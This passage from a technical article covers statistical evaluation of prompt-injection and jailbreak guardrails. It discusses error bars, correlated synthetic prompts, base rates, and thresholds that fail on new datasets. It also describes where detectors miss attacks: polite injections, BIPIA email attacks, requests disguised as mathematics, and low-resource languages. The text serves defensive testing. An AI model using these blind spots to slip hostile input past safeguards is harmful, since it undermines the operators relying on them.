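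Munirathinam then tested 50 new documents, 30 of which contained injections. The style detector alone found none of the injections. Munirathinam contrasts this with an F1 of 1.000 on the first benchmark, but the results table gives that score only for the style detector combined with the rules. It is fairer to compare nearly identical combinations of detectors, which caught all 30 injections in the first benchmark and 22 of 30 in the new documents.

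The first benchmark's injections were blatant commands, some in capital letters, in the middle of calm business prose. The new ones matched the polite tone of the document around them. If Munirathinam had generated 3,000 attacks from the original templates and the detectors had caught them all, the sampling error would have been tiny, but the test still would not have measured how well the detectors catch polite injections.

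### How much a small test can rule out

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error next to every score. Miller works at Anthropic. For a proportion p measured on n independent prompts:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate p. A guardrail that catches 40 of 50 unsafe prompts has a recall of 80% and a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so its interval is 69% to 91%. With 145 prompts, the size of Young's new set, the interval extends at most about 8 points on either side.

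This formula is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true performance. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when a guardrail makes no mistakes, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has this formula, with z = 1.96 for 95%:

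( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 40 out of 50, it gives a range of 67% to 89%. Miller agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that the simpler formula works for tests with thousands of independent questions.

Neither formula applies to F1, which is not a simple proportion. Bowyer and colleagues instead draw many plausible sets of true rates from the observed counts and calculate F1 for each set. In the 50 new documents, the detectors caught 22 injections, missed 8 and raised 2 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.815 with a Bayesian interval of about 0.66 to 0.89.

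There is a simpler rule for a test with no errors. If a guardrail's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no errors in 80 documents, the overall error rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The limits for the miss rate and the false-positive rate are higher because each is measured on only some of the documents. The miss rate, measured on the 30 documents that contained attacks, could be as high as 9.5%. The false-positive rate, measured on the other 50, could be as high as 5.8%.

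### When one template produces many prompts

These limits assume that every prompt is an independent test, which is rarely true of synthetic data. If a guardrail recognises one prompt from a template, it will probably recognise the others too. Let k be the number of prompts from each template, and ρ the correlation between a guardrail's results on two prompts from the same template. Then n prompts carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

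n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Every prompt counts in full if the correlation is 0, but all the prompts from a template count as one if it is 1. Suppose a set has 80 attacks, ten from each of eight templates, with a correlation of 0.5. The attacks then count as 80/5.5, or about 15, so a guardrail that missed none of them could still have a miss rate of 19%.

Munirathinam's benchmark appears to pair each of six documents with each of five attack styles, giving 30 attacks. Grouped by style, with the same assumed correlation, they count as about nine independent attacks, which raises the highest plausible miss rate from 9.5% to about 29%. The rules alone missed six attacks, the same number as in each style, so they may have missed one style completely.

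The 50 new documents offer a rough check on the assumed correlation. They contain six attacks from each of five families. The detectors caught all six attacks in three families, three in the fourth and one in the fifth. A standard estimate from these counts puts the correlation at about 0.6, so the assumed 0.5 is not extreme.

Miller provides a standard error that accounts for groups. For the recall of 22/30 on the new documents, it is 15 points, compared with 8 if the attacks were independent. The interval would then be 43% to 103%, which has an impossible upper limit. Five groups are too few for the method. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals for grouped questions at every size tested. When there are no errors, Miller's grouped formula also gives a standard error of zero, so the tester has to assume a correlation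 or estimate it from other results.

Large test sets have the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test was three times as large after accounting for several questions sharing each passage. On a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. Ant Group expanded 562 prompts to 3,435 by translating them, so its security benchmark probably also contains less information than its size suggests.

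*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a prompt-injection gateway, sorts 25,000 prompts into 21,807 groups of near-copies and calculates its intervals from the groups. This method could miss the link between two of Munirathinam's attacks that put the same instruction in different documents, because most of their text differs. The maker of a synthetic dataset knows which template produced each prompt and can publish this with the data.

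### Comparing two guardrails on the same prompts

When two guardrails classify the same prompts, such as a set of 200 unsafe ones, they can differ clearly even if their intervals overlap.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 150 | 22 |
| A misses | 8 | 20 |

On the same 200 prompts, A's recall is 86% and B's is 79%. The paired 95% interval for the 7-point difference is 1.7 to 12.3 points. If the guardrails had classified separate sets of 200 prompts, the interval would be −0.4 to 14.4 points, so B might be as good as A. The paired interval is narrower because some prompts are hard for both guardrails, and using the same prompts removes that source of variation.

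McNemar's test uses only the 30 prompts on which the guardrails disagree. If the guardrails were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on any of these prompts, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, would be 1.6%.

*Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) uses this test on a filter that screens documents before a language model reads them. Across 986 queries, attacks succeeded 134 times without the filter and 56 times with it. The filter stopped 86 of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but 8 others succeeded only with it, a split far too uneven to be chance.

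A paired test measures sampling error, so it cannot detect bias. In Munirathinam's first benchmark, adding the style detector to the rules caught six attacks that the rules alone had missed and caused no new errors. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.031, which would usually count as significant. But if all six attacks had the same style, they are closer to one observation than to six. The style detector also caught nothing on the new documents.

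If two guardrails disagree on 15% of unsafe prompts, a test needs about 1,300 unsafe prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in their recall, according to Miller's sample-size formula. This is another reason not to rely on rankings of guardrails that have similar scores and were tested on only a few hundred prompts.

### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Even if recall and the false-positive rate stay exactly the same in use, precision usually does not. With p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

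precision = pr / ( pr + (1 − p)f )

The next table shows what happens to 100,000 prompts when recall is 90%.

| Unsafe share | Unsafe prompts caught | False alarms at a 5% rate | Precision | False alarms at a 1% rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 999 | 8.3% |

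In a balanced test set, nearly every prompt flagged at the 5% false-positive rate is unsafe. If one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, the same guardrail raises about 55 false alarms for every unsafe prompt it catches. AUC is the same in all four rows because it does not depend on the share of prompts that are unsafe.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for defences against deception. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, a defence with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of 47.4%. Since operators rarely know how common attacks are, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack rates. It also warns that a false-positive rate measured on deliberately difficult harmless cases may overstate the rate in ordinary traffic. Checking only high-risk actions, such as large money transfers, can raise precision because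 attacks are more common among them.

The precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking 5% of customers' messages would ruin most products, but sending them to a slower second check might be acceptable. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) estimates the workload of such a check for AI agents. At the default threshold, a probe trained on ordinary data sent a median of 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, even in applications covered by its training data. Checking them at one second each would take about 88 hours. Different training data, including harmless text that resembles an injection, reduced this to 74,000 outputs and 21 hours.

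A small test is a poor guide to precision when attacks are rare. Munirathinam's first benchmark gives a precision of 100%, but with no false alarms in 50 documents, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%. If one document in 1,000 contained an attack, precision could then be as low as 1.7%, even with perfect recall. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent harmless documents with no false alarms.

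### A threshold carried to other datasets

The calculations above hold recall and the false-positive rate fixed, but both can change when an operator uses the same threshold on prompts from a new source. In *Confidently Wrong* (June 2026), Biswas tested this with three prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in the public deepset dataset, then kept that threshold for every other test.

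There were five tests, but one used deepset itself and another contained only harmless prompts. Two others used BIPIA, with attacks at the end of emails and tables. BIPIA's "harmful" attacks insert scams or misinformation, and its "hijack" attacks change the form of the model's answer, for example by making it translate the text. Each cell in the results table shows the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

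| Test | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, used to set the threshold | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| BIPIA, harmful attacks | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| BIPIA, hijack attacks | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| NotInject, harmless prompts only | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% |

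Miss rates range from 1% to 97%, and the change of data source does not explain all of that variation. The detectors already missed 53–84% of attacks on deepset, and all three missed a smaller share of the jailbreaks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 also missed a smaller share of the harmful BIPIA attacks. The false-positive rates are clearer evidence that the thresholds do not carry over to other datasets. The target was 1%, but the rate exceeded 10% in nine of the twelve detector-test combinations outside deepset. This count treats BIPIA's two tests separately, although they share the same harmless documents.

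Sampling error explains little of this increase. One percent of 399 is about four prompts, so a few unusual prompts determined each threshold. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 399 is 0.4% to 2.5%, so the true false-positive rate on prompts like deepset's could easily be twice the target, but it could not plausibly be 46%. Biswas's published intervals for the miss rates don't include the uncertainty in the threshold, because they vary only the attacks and keep the threshold fixed.

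The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as their number. Biswas also set thresholds using harmless prompts from each of the other sources and tested the same detectors on the same attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 21.7% of the harmful BIPIA attacks with the deepset threshold, 68.3% with one set on BIPIA's own harmless documents, 85.0% with one from the jailbreak dataset and 100% with one from NotInject.

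*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found a similar effect with a probe. After the researchers set its threshold on harmless prompts with alarming words, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Threshold choice can also distort comparisons between detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tunes thresholds on validation data for the detectors it trains but keeps the default settings for outside products, and warns that F1 differences between the two groups may come from the thresholds. Goehausen and Sousa instead use one threshold for all 16 of Gate AI's test datasets.

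### A wrong threshold or a failed ranking

A high miss rate on a new source can have two causes. If the detector still ranks attacks above harmless text but all its scores have shifted, a new threshold will fix the problem. If it no longer ranks them correctly, no threshold will help much.

On BIPIA, ProtectAI v2 tended to score attacks lower than harmless documents, with an AUC of 0.44 on the harmful attacks and 0.42 on the hijacks. When its threshold was reset to flag 1% of BIPIA's harmless documents, it missed more than 98% of both kinds of attack. It had missed fewer with the deepset threshold only because it also flagged 40% of the harmless documents. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.63 on the hijacks and missed 96% of them after the same adjustment.

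Biswas also asked a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each text contained an injection, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. On the hijacks, the model had an AUC of 0.91 but missed 80.5% at its deepset threshold. It flagged only about 0.1% of the harmless documents, so there was room to lower the threshold. Biswas attributes the failure entirely to the threshold, which may be too optimistic, because a detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Biswas does not report this model's recall with a reset threshold.

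An operator also needs to know how many missed attacks would succeed. Without any other defence, Qwen2.5-7B followed 41% of the BIPIA injections. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 56% of the injections, and 25% of all injections both got past it and worked. The attacks it missed were about as likely to work as those it caught. Using a different main model or adding a check before sensitive actions would change the 25% but not the guardrail's miss rate.

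### Recall when few false alarms are allowed

Akinrele and Gowda measured how many attacks detectors catch when the tester sets a new threshold for each test set. They tested their own detectors on new prompts from the training sources and on their three held-out sets. They also included ProtectAI v2, without retraining it. The table shows recall at a 5% false-positive rate. For the detectors they trained, recall is averaged over three random splits of the training data.

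| Detector | Known sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| Sentence embeddings | 71.4% | 41.5% | 9.6% | 23.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa plus rule-based score | 96.0% | 58.8% | 43.0% | 31.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

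RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models the researchers trained as classifiers. ProtectAI v2 comes last on three test sets and first on Qualifire. The simplest detector, which uses only word frequencies, comes second on the set where NotInject supplies the harmless prompts. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that the best detector depends on the kind of prompt and on how many false alarms the operator will accept. On the NotInject set, for example, the word-frequency detector has the highest average F1 across the safe and unsafe classes, but DeBERTa catches more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

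DeBERTa's 60.0% on the NotInject set has a standard deviation of 37 points across the three training runs, so its lead over the word-frequency model could easily disappear with another run. Testing one trained copy on more prompts would not reveal this variation.

The results from known sources also depend on very few harmless prompts. That test set contains only 40, so a 5% false-positive rate means two false alarms, and a 1% rate allows none. At 1%, recall therefore depends on the single highest-scoring harmless prompt. The Qualifire set has 1,993 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows about 20 false alarms. Among the detectors that Akinrele and Gowda trained, the best recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 74.4% on known sources and 11.8% on Qualifire, and the Qualifire figure is much more precise.

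All these figures depend on the tester knowing which threshold gives the desired false-positive rate on each set, as do Liu's results for agent data. An operator has to choose the threshold before the new prompts arrive, so recall and the false-positive rate in use could both differ from those in the table.

Akinrele and Gowda attribute the low recall largely to poor calibration, meaning that the scores do not match the true probability of an attack. Calibration matters when an operator applies a threshold set on one source to another, but it cannot explain the figures in the table. Recall at a given false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, which standard recalibration methods such as temperature scaling do not change. If a detector catches 12% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, the other 88% score below the highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts, and they would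 still do so after recalibration.

### Setting the threshold on a product's own traffic

An operator can control the false-positive rate by setting the threshold on the product's own traffic, which *Prompt-Injection Probes* tested as one option. If attacks are rare, this may not require labels. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe and the operator chooses a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic. The false-positive rate is then between 0.9% and 1.0%, whether the guardrail catches every unsafe prompt or none.

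The sample has to be large. If a guardrail hits a 1% target on 399 prompts, its true rate could be between 0.4% and 2.5%. With 4,000 independent prompts, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.4%. Several prompts from the same user, automated process or template provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. The operator also has to repeat the check when the product or its users change.

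A team can use unlabelled traffic to set a guardrail's false-positive rate, but not to measure its recall. If one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, the team would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 30 unsafe ones. Even if the guardrail caught all 30, its miss rate could be as high as 9.5%.

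## Which further tests show that a guardrail generalises

Before collecting new prompts, a team with one public and one synthetic score can run four controls that take little effort. These test whether prompt length, source, copied prompts or a faulty procedure could explain the scores. The team then needs prompts from elsewhere, chosen according to the error it most wants to find.

### Four controls on the data a team already has

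A classifier that sees only the length of each prompt shows how well length predicts the label. Suppose a language model wrote unsafe prompts of about 400 characters, and the safe prompts are chat messages of about 60. A rule that flags anything over 200 characters would label almost every prompt in that test set correctly. If length alone gives an AUC of 0.90, a guardrail's AUC of 0.95 on the same prompts is weak evidence that it recognises harm.

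A source classifier is most useful when safe and unsafe prompts come from different places, such as customer logs and a language model. The tester trains it to predict where each prompt came from, then labels each prompt safe or unsafe, whichever is more common in the predicted source. If this method scores nearly as well as the guardrail, the test cannot show that the guardrail does more than recognise sources.

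*PIDS-Bench*, a public benchmark for prompt-injection detectors from Kookmin University, tested whether a harmless prompt's length or text revealed which of the benchmark's public collections it came from. Guesses based on length alone were right 54.9% of the time, compared with 76.1% for always guessing the largest collection. A classifier using the text reached 79.4%. A detector could therefore have learned little about a prompt's source from its length, though the wording gave some clues.

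Training on random labels checks the test procedure. The tester shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier from scratch and tests it on held-out prompts with their shuffled labels. These labels are unrelated to the prompts, so the AUC should be about 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means that test prompts or their labels leaked into training. To detect leaks through near-copies, the tester must give all prompts in each group of near-copies the same random label. Otherwise two copies get unrelated labels, and memorising one does not help the classifier predict the label of the other.

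A search for near-duplicates finds prompts that are almost copies of each other, so that the tester can keep them on the same side of the split between training and test data. One common method cuts each prompt into overlapping pieces of five characters, then divides the number of distinct pieces two prompts share by the total number of distinct pieces across both prompts. Two prompts with 100 distinct pieces each, 90 of them shared, score 90/110, or 0.82, so they count as near-copies if the cut-off is 0.8. The search misses translations and thorough rewrites. A detector can also benefit from training on the same source as the test without having seen any of the test's attacks, as Liu's results for PIGuard showed.

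### Gate AI: sixteen benchmarks and one threshold

Goehausen and Sousa used versions of all four controls in their test of Gate AI, their own company's product. The test covered 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 samples and used the same threshold for every benchmark. At a false-positive rate of 1.0%, the detector caught 95.4% of attacks and had an F1 of 97.4%.

Using the same threshold on every dataset reveals weak results. F1 was 98.7% on one mixed dataset, 80.2% on BIPIA and 74.6% on a set of role-playing prompts. Choosing a separate threshold for the role-playing prompts raised F1 to 83.6%, but with a false-positive rate of 7.9%. Reporting only the results at each dataset's best threshold would have hidden this adjustment.

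The headline scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests on known sources, so they are not evidence about new ones. Goehausen and Sousa also chose the threshold on the same held-out predictions they scored, which largely guarantees the 1% false-positive rate. The leave-one-dataset-out results in the same report are better evidence of generalisation.

Two of the controls are also weaker than they look. For the random-label control, Goehausen and Sousa shuffled the labels and compared them with the detector's existing predictions, without retraining. Almost any predictions would match shuffled labels only by chance, so this control cannot reveal a leak. Flagging every prompt would give the same F1 of 84.4% that the control produced, because about 73% of the samples are attacks.

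The other weak control is a classifier that predicts whether a prompt came from the training or the test part of a dataset. If the dataset was split at random, the classifier should do no better than chance, even if the whole dataset differs greatly from real traffic. It would be more informative to use the classifier to compare the test set with a sample of the product's own prompts.

Goehausen and Sousa list what their benchmarks leave out, including very long documents, many languages, legal and clinical writing, and attackers who study the detector. They also state that the product that customers receive was trained further on internal data, so its error rates may differ.

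### Seven tests that need new prompts

The tests below fill some of those gaps. The team should use the same guardrail version, threshold and labelling policy in every test, so that any change in the score comes from the prompts.

| Test | What else stays fixed | What varies | Error it exposes | Main cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from after the release | The way of collecting them | Date | Reliance on attacks and topics known at release | Repeated collection and labelling | Whether later attacks will look similar |
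| Private prompts from outsiders | The kinds of harm covered | Author | Contamination and the builder's own habits | Writers, reviewers and secure storage | How often users send such prompts |
| Pairs that differ only in harm | Topic, length and style | Harm | Judging by topic or keyword | Careful editing and checking | Error rates on ordinary prompts |
| Hard benign prompts | The safe label | Alarming words and themes | False alarms on legitimate work | Finding real examples | Missed attacks |
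| Paraphrases | Request and label | Wording or format | Reliance on particular phrases | Checking that the meaning is the same | Whether it recognises new kinds of harm |
| Other languages | Request and label | Language | Uneven protection between languages | Native speakers | Harms that the original language lacks |
| Live traffic | Product and its users | Whatever people send | Misses and false alarms in use | Labelling thousands of prompts, privacy | Rare harms and future traffic |

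### Prompts from after the release

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own predicted labels reduced the average miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

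The rise in misses is good evidence that a detector's score goes out of date, but the rate of decay may be different today. The harmless prompts came from a collection of real chats and the jailbreaks from other sites, so in every month the detector could have told them apart by their source. Piet and colleagues also sampled prompts from one of the jailbreak sites in proportion to users' votes, as a stand-in for real use. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

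The production guardrail described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* gives a more recent example. Sangfor updated it six times between April and June 2026, each time for a threat that had got past it, and used prompts from real traffic to test earlier versions on threats they had not yet trained on. On requests disguised as mathematics, the last of the six threats, F1 developed like this:

| Version | Threats added to training so far | F1 on disguised mathematics |
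|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 57.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 62.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 64.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 68.7% |
| 6 | 6, including this one | 97.0% |

Flagging every prompt in this set would give an F1 of 62.4%, so the five earlier updates did little to prepare the guardrail for the sixth threat, although each had brought it above 95% on the threat it targeted. A test on last month's new attacks shows that a team can repair a guardrail quickly, which is useful, but it does not show that the guardrail will recognise next month's attacks.

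The test sets also cannot give an error rate for all traffic. The study describes them as harmful prompts that the guardrail let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. The role-play set must also contain prompts that the guardrail got right, because version 4 had an F1 of 87.3% on it before its training covered that threat, and a set made only of a guardrail's errors would give that guardrail an F1 of zero. The sets range from 184 prompts on dangerous safety advice to 3,829 on false territorial claims.

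To check its own data, the study recreated three published attacks. On one that rewrites requests in classical Chinese, version 6 of the guardrail had an F1 of 94.0%, up from 74.8% for version 0. This set has no harmless prompts, so those scores correspond to a recall of 89% for version 6 and 60% for version 0. The improvement is evidence that the guardrail's training transfers to a new source of prompts, but only for a technique it had been trained on.

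### Private prompts, and what secrecy costs

A guardrail can be tested further on unpublished prompts written by outsiders, who do not share the builder's assumptions about how people phrase harmful requests. The guardrail cannot have trained on them. Gray Swan, which sells AI security products, uses private prompts on a large scale to test AI models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes its own benchmarks, keeps the prompts private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes the scores and a description of its methods. It tests models together with their safeguards, so the results do not show how well a guardrail works by itself.

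Readers cannot check the labels in a private test set. Astroware AI could point to a harmless joke that a public benchmark had labelled harmful, but nobody outside Gray Swan can look for such errors in its private set, or rerun the test on a guardrail the company left out. A private set is also hard to keep secret. If the guardrail runs on its maker's servers, the maker receives every test prompt, and a contract has to forbid it from training on them.

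*PIDS-Bench*, by contrast, makes its files public, each with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone can repeat the test or dispute a label, but guardrail makers can now also train on the prompts. Sangfor's study has the same problem because it released all nine of its test sets.

A checksum can combine some of the advantages of public and private test sets. The licence for one collection in *PIDS-Bench* forbids republishing the text, so the release replaces those prompts with their checksums. A reader with a licensed copy can restore the exact prompts. A tester could also publish the checksum of a private test set before the test, and release the prompts once new prompts have replaced them in the test. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the set after seeing the results.

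Private prompts are worth the loss of reproducibility when a buyer is choosing a guardrail, because the buyer can inspect them even if others cannot. Readers of a published claim need to be able to check at least some of the prompts. To serve both purposes, a tester can have outsiders write 400 prompts, publish a random half and keep the rest private. The two halves should be about equally hard, so if a later version of a guardrail does much better on the published half, contamination is the likely reason.

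### Pairs that differ only in harm

Pairs of harmless and malicious prompts on the same topic expose a guardrail that reacts to the topic instead of the request. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) shows how to build such prompts with a language model. Each of its 115 sets contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious prompt about the same task, with the same level of detail, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one, for 805 prompts in total. A second model judges the intent of each prompt, and the first rewrites those that are too harmless or too malicious. Sets that still fail are dropped, which may remove hard cases along with bad ones, so a team using the method should have people look at the rejected sets.

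Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately gives nearly the same information as counting the pairs in which a guardrail gets both halves right, and it also shows which error is more common. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined published pairs of texts, including reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion. One language model classified 95.5% of one half and 92.0% of the other correctly. If its errors on the two halves were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.955 × 0.920 = 87.9% of pairs, and the actual figure was 87.7%. The calculated and actual figures differed by at most 0.8 percentage points for every model and group of pairs tested.

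All four models misclassified the same 170 texts in the review collection. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared fewer than one on average. A tester who finds shared errors like these should read the prompts, because the edit may have left misleading cues in place or the label may be wrong.

False alarms on the harmless half of matched pairs should also be compared with false alarms on ordinary harmless inputs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested models as image guardrails, using pairs of harmful and harmless images that differed only in the overlaid text. One model flagged 60.2% of the harmless images in these pairs, but it also flagged 47.7% of the benchmark's ordinary harmless images, so most of its false alarms had little to do with failing to distinguish the paired images.

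### Hard benign prompts from somebody else

*PIDS-Bench* contains 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble injections, such as questions about system prompts and computer security. The researchers wrote 600 of them and took the other 872 from public collections of chats and instructions. They selected those 872 by topic, not by how any detector had classified them. A second annotator, who could not see the first annotator's labels, agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 of 200 cases.

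DeBERTa, the best detector trained for the study, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary held-out prompts. The researchers then expanded its training data with 419 hard benign examples in the style of their own prompts.

| Harmless prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From outside collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

A builder who tested only on home-made prompts would have concluded that the extra training solved the problem. Increasing the added examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference to results on the outside prompts. The study did not try adding examples that resemble the outside prompts, which might work better.

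Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. With F1 held at 0.95 or more, DeBERTa's lowest achievable false-positive rate on the outside prompts averaged 22.6% over five training runs. In one run, it confidently misclassified 32% of all the hard benign prompts, giving them scores of at least 0.9.

The origin of the prompts also affects which guardrail looks better. ProtectAI v2 flagged 41.0% of the researchers' prompts and 8.3% of the outside ones. Llama Guard 3-1B, a guardrail for harmful content, flagged 9.7% and 23.7% respectively. A buyer worried about false alarms would choose Llama Guard after the first test and ProtectAI after the second. Neither set of prompts predicts the false-positive rate in ordinary traffic, where most prompts are not about security. The prompts are all in English, and the benchmark does not include attackers who adapt.

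The training data for the guardrail in *HaloGuard 1.0* drew on 155,769 harmless counterparts of harmful prompts. The *PIDS-Bench* result is also a reason to test that guardrail on harmless prompts from a different source.

### Paraphrases and other languages

A paraphrase test compares a guardrail's decisions on differently worded versions of the same request. The tester should reword safe prompts as well as unsafe ones, because a guardrail that flags any unusual wording will appear robust if the test rewords only unsafe prompts. Someone also has to check that the rewording hasn't changed what the user is requesting, since a softened request may need a different label.

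The format of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. *PIDS-Bench* took prompts from its hard benign set and changed only the text around them. DeBERTa flagged 38% of the full set in its original form. It flagged 72% of the selected prompts when they were placed inside a data format that software uses, 80% when they had surrounding text, and 92% when they followed an official-looking opening. A company that passes documents and tool outputs through its guardrail should therefore test prompts in the form the guardrail will receive.

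Translation tests need people who speak the language. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes work by Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source guardrail tools. Native speakers rated a model's answers to 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. The team turned the recurring failures into guardrail policies in English and Farsi, and found that guardrails often gave different scores under identical policies in the two languages. These guardrails checked answers, so the result shows a risk for guardrails that check prompts, but not how large that risk is. Pakzad also points out that a guardrail cannot determine from text alone whether an aid organisation exists or a law is current. A test whose labels depend on such facts requires information the guardrail does not have.

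Machine translation is cheaper, but it is least reliable in languages with little training data, where the test matters most. Sangfor's automated process failed to fix only one of 15 threats, an attack in such a language. The study attributes the failure to the language models that wrote the new training examples, which were weak in these languages. A synthetic test in the same language would probably have the same weakness.

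### A live-traffic audit, worked out

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives two reasons to keep testing a guardrail after launch. The policy the guardrail learned in training may differ from the operator's, and traffic changes as users and attackers change. An audit addresses both problems if reviewers label a random sample of prompts under the operator's policy.

Suppose a guardrail checks a million prompts in a month, flags 2,000 and allows 998,000. Reviewers read a random 500 of the allowed prompts and find one harmful prompt. The estimated share of allowed prompts that are harmful is therefore 0.2%, or about 2,000 misses.

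The 95% interval, calculated from exact binomial probabilities, runs from about 50 to 11,000 misses. If there were 50 misses among the 998,000, a sample of 500 would contain at least one only 2.5% of the time, and if there were 11,000, it would contain one or none only 2.5% of the time.

To estimate recall, the reviewers also need to read the 2,000 flagged prompts. If 1,500 of them are harmful and an estimated 1,996 harmful prompts were missed, the estimated recall is 1,500/(1,500 + 1,996), or 43%, but anything from 12% to 97% is consistent with the sample. The false-positive rate is much more certain, at 500 false alarms among roughly 996,500 safe prompts, or 0.05%.

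A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to review. If the reviewers read 15,000 allowed prompts and found 30 harmful ones, the estimate would still be about 2,000 misses, with an interval of about 1,350 to 2,850. Recall would be between 34% and 53%. At 30 seconds per prompt, 500 prompts take about four hours to review and 15,000 take 125 hours.

Reviewers will find misses faster if they read more of the prompts that scored just below the threshold, but they will still be uncertain about the rest. Suppose 18,000 of the allowed prompts scored near the threshold and the other 980,000 scored low. The reviewers read 250 from each group and find 10 harmful prompts in the first and none in the second. That suggests 720 misses near the threshold, but up to about 11,700 could still be among the low-scoring prompts, which the guardrail rated safest.

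Reviewers' mistakes can also make such a small rate unreliable. The two *PIDS-Bench* annotators disagreed on 0.5% of prompts, more than twice the 0.2% in this example. A second reviewer should therefore check every prompt that the first marks as harmful, though this will not catch harmful prompts that the first one missed.

Published results from live traffic often cover only one kind of error. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* and *Constitutional Classifiers++* report refusal rates, which put an upper limit on the number of false alarms but don't measure how many harmful requests in the same traffic got through.

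Tests of whole models also support random sampling over hand-picked hard prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random conversations with OpenAI's earlier models and had a new model write the next answer. They used the results to predict whether each kind of bad behaviour would become more or less common after release. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction was right 92% of the time. Predictions from real prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time, close to chance.

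The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one was too low by a factor of 21. Replaying recorded traffic is simpler for a guardrail, which only has to classify each prompt rather than continue the conversation. Outside researchers rarely have recorded traffic, and Piet and colleagues say they built their own dataset for privacy reasons. Williams and colleagues found that public chat data gave weaker but still informative predictions, so it is a reasonable substitute before launch.

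### An order of work, and the claim each step supports

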